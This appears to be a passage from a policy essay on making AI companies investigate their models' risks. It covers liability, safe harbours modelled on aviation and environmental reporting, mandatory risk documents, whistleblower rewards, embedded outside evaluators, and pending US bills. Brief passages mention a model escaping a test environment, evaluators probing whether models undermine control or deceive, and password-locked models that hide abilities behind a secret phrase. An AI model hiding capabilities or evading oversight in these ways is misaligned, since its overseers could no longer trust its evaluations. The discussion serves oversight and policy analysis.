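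Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, strongly supports liability but objects to using it as an argument against regulation. The objection is good because liability gives a company no reason to worry about the part of a disaster it could never pay for. Strict liability for the company also doesn't make its officers personally liable, unless lawmakers extend the responsible corporate officer doctrine from food and drugs to AI.

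### Protecting people who report

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which can't punish pilots, began running a confidential system instead. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an accidental violation, even if the FAA learns of it another way. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and a pilot found to have broken the rules in the previous five years can't use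 it. NASA removes names before it shares the reports.

Pilots and other aviation workers have filed more than two million reports, recently about 100,000 a year. Some probably report to protect themselves rather than the public, but the information is useful either way. Because reporting is voluntary, nobody can tell from the number of reports how often a mistake happens. Collecting warnings also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on them. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators found records of more than 15,000 earlier times planes and helicopters had come too close at that airport.

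Anonymity would be harder to protect in an AI version of NASA's reporting system. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies could have filed a report that a model escaped from a test environment at a leading American lab. Competitors might identify the lab from the technical details alone. NASA's system also protects the person who made the mistake, so an AI version would have to protect the engineer who misconfigured a test as well as the company.

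The US Environmental Protection Agency's 1995 audit policy is closer to the officer's situation because it applies to companies that search for their own violations. A company can avoid the punitive part of a fine if it finds a violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days, usually fixes it within 60, and meets several other conditions. Without a systematic audit, it can still have that part reduced by 75%. The 21 days begin once any employee has good reason to think a violation may have occurred, so managers can't delay the deadline by leaving an email about it unread.

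By October 1999 about 670 organisations had reported possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities. But Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) concluded in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* that companies mostly reported minor violations, such as missing paperwork, while the agency's inspectors tended to find more serious ones. Companies may have fixed the serious violations quietly, or never looked for them. Short and Toffel (2008) found in *Coerced Confessions* that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced an inspection or other enforcement. This suggests that a safe harbour works best when companies think somebody might catch them anyway.

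More encouragingly, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that reported themselves went on to have fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals. They may have been better managed to begin with, but most of them don't seem to have used the policy as cover for carelessness.

Critics usually object that safe harbours excuse wrongdoing. A company could save money by ignoring a rule for years, then audit itself and ask for forgiveness. To prevent this, the agency's policy lets officials recover whatever the company gained from the violation. It also excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. Excluding serious harm is fair to the victims, but it removes the protection just when a company has most to hide. Such a policy would not reassure a lab that suspects its model helped attack a hospital and is deciding whether to search its logs.

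Under the audit policy, the agency normally won't recommend prosecuting a company that meets the conditions, but it can still recommend prosecuting individual managers. An officer who orders an audit earns the company leniency but may produce evidence against themselves. If lawmakers want a named officer to search for problems, the safe harbour has to cover that officer too, at least for honest mistakes.

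A safe harbour does little for tests before release. An officer who finds a dangerous capability at that stage has usually not broken any law, so there is no penalty to forgive. The loss comes from the delayed launch and the cost of fixing the model. Safe harbours suit searches of old logs much better, because those searches may reveal harm that has already happened. The White House task force reportedly wants to limit liability for companies that disclose incidents, which would help with these searches but not with the three-week test.

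### Requiring documents

Lawmakers can require companies to gather information about AI risks, whether or not an officer wants it, instead of persuading the officer to look. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) recommends 15 policies to produce evidence about these risks. Most require documents, including internal and external risk assessments and reports on what happens after release. The authorities would see the full documents, and the public would see redacted versions.

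The paper separates rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they go about it. Uncertainty about the dangers can be a reason to wait before banning something, but it is a reason to require documents sooner, since they reduce the uncertainty. Requiring documents also addresses the objection that regulation should wait for stronger evidence of harm, because the companies control much of that evidence.

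Casper and colleagues also recognise that companies have an incentive not to write things down. They quote advice on a legal website that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw may later implicate the company in a lawsuit. But if every developer has to produce a risk assessment, a missing one becomes suspicious, and staff can write down a concern without seeming disloyal. Casper and colleagues expect the requirement to create a duty of due diligence in practice, because outsiders could judge the quality of each company's work.

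To discourage empty documents, Casper and colleagues propose letting courts compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors. As of February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they examined had such a rule. Suppose four labs test for hacking with 50 million tokens and a fifth uses 2.5 million. A judge could ask the fifth lab why it used fewer without needing to understand elicitation. The comparison helps much less if all five use 2.5 million, and each lab might prefer to copy its competitors rather than do better.

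The paper concedes that information from these rules could lead to more regulation or liability, but argues that a democratic society should be free to act on what it learns. That is a reasonable defence of the policy, but it won't reassure an officer who expects to be the first person sued. Required documents work better when somebody checks them, because the officer still chooses who writes the risk assessment and how much time that person gets.

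### Paying people to speak up

Whistleblower rewards give employees a reason to pass on information that an officer would rather keep quiet. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays people between 10% and 30% of what it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. It has paid out over $2 billion since 2011. The False Claims Act also rewards people who expose fraud against the government.

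*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees revealed 41% of the large frauds in its sample from health care, where the government is a major customer and these rewards are often available, compared with 14% of those in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that money matters. Rewards might also tempt employees to go straight to the government instead of warning their managers, though the SEC has said that most insiders who received awards had first raised their concerns internally.

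These rewards would work poorly for AI under current law. Even 30% of the largest fine for a violation of California's SB 53 is only $300,000, and an AI researcher may own far more than that in shares that would lose value if a launch failed. Rewards based on fines also don't help an employee who reports a danger before anyone has broken a law. Lawmakers could offer a fixed reward for evidence of a serious danger that the company had failed to assess, but they would have to decide who judges the evidence.

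### Bringing outsiders into the lab

Outside evaluators who work inside a company can find things that its officers never asked about, so an officer can no longer guarantee ignorance by skipping a test. If the evaluators may find a dangerous capability next month, the officer is better off finding it now, while there is more time to fix it.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It gave six METR staff equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

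METR's first assessment under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much the redaction right matters. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended heavily on it.

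METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's executives can dispute that judgement, but they can no longer say that nobody raised the possibility.

Redactions hide evidence from the public, but the company still has the full version, and a court could later order the company to produce it. Redactions therefore do little to restore an officer's excuse of not having known. They do make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the officer responded sensibly.

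The four organisations working inside OpenAI are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators and the value of the work, but also thought the pilot fell short of Altman's promise.

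Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Rights over publication |
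|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six staff | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto, and METR can say when it uses this right |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use, for six staff over four months | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, and Apollo can explain the limits on its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The company's alignment evaluations, over six weeks | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
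| METR and Goodfire at OpenAI | An agreed scope for each | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

The biggest difference is that a redaction hides something an evaluator has found, while a narrow scope can stop the evaluator from finding it. An officer who would once have approved a weak test could instead agree to a narrow assessment. This may already be a problem at OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, according to Apollo, OpenAI narrowed the pilot in a way that might prevent Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users. OpenAI may have had good security reasons, and because Apollo had the right to describe the pilot's limits, the public could at least hear about them.

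Evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. In early 2026 METR studied the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it contested redactions. METR also let companies leave the exercise quietly. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company, which removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator that can only work by invitation still has a reason to avoid offending the company. A legal right of access would mostly remove that reason.

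### Who decides what counts as a proper test

All these rules work better if somebody can tell a proper test from a weak one. A duty to inquire needs a standard, and so does a safe harbour that rewards systematic searches. The nuclear rule has one because engineers can compare a part with its technical specification, but there is no agreed specification for everything an AI model should be unable to do.

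At present, developers mostly set the standard themselves. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) objects that laws such as California's require companies to follow safety frameworks that they wrote. A developer could comply fully with its framework and still have an unsafe system. A company with a vague framework may also face less legal risk than one that promises specific tests and misses one of them.

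Courts don't have to accept an industry's normal practice. In 1932 a US appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. Few tug owners provided radios, but the court thought the whole industry might have fallen behind. A judge could say the same about small token budgets. But the ruling would come after the disaster, and other officers would still not know how large a budget would be enough.

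A public body such as the UK's AISI could set minimum budgets and methods for elicitation, though it would have to revise them often as models improve. A duty to test before public release would still miss some of the danger, even if the test were excellent. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

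Regulators could also check how well a company's testers find a model's abilities. Researchers have trained "password-locked" models, which hide an ability unless the user's prompt contains a secret phrase, to see whether evaluators can elicit it without the phrase. A regulator could give each company a few such models and measure how many hidden abilities its testers found. A team that missed most of them would have trouble defending its report on the real model. Companies might prepare for this particular exercise, and a real model's abilities may be harder to find. Even so, superficial testing would be much less likely to pass this check than to satisfy a rule that only requires an evaluation to take place.

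### What Congress is considering

Members of Congress have made three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which was law as of 4 December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Their prospects are uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, September 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

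| Proposal | Main provisions, according to Transformer | Effect on an officer who would rather not test |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Others may find the danger, and the company may have to pay even if nobody there knew |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | The officer can't launch without satisfying the regulator |
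| FRONTIER Act, as Representative Lori Trahan has revised it | Evaluations and a power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards | The regulator may find the danger, but there is no federal standard for the officer to meet |

The MONITOR Act would probably change the officer's choice most. Skipping a test usually helps an officer launch on time, but if the company needs approval, a missing test could stop the launch. Drug companies pay for large clinical trials for this reason. The benefit depends on what evidence the regulator accepts, and a regulator with too few experts might approve models based on the same weak tests.

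The SAFE AI Act combines more of these approaches. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties, and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That power might make an officer reluctant to discover such a danger, but with government evaluators on site, it would be risky to count on nobody else finding it. The announcement mentions neither a named executive nor a safe harbour for companies that report their own problems. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, so even if Congress passed it immediately, officers could release several more generations of models before the evaluators arrived.
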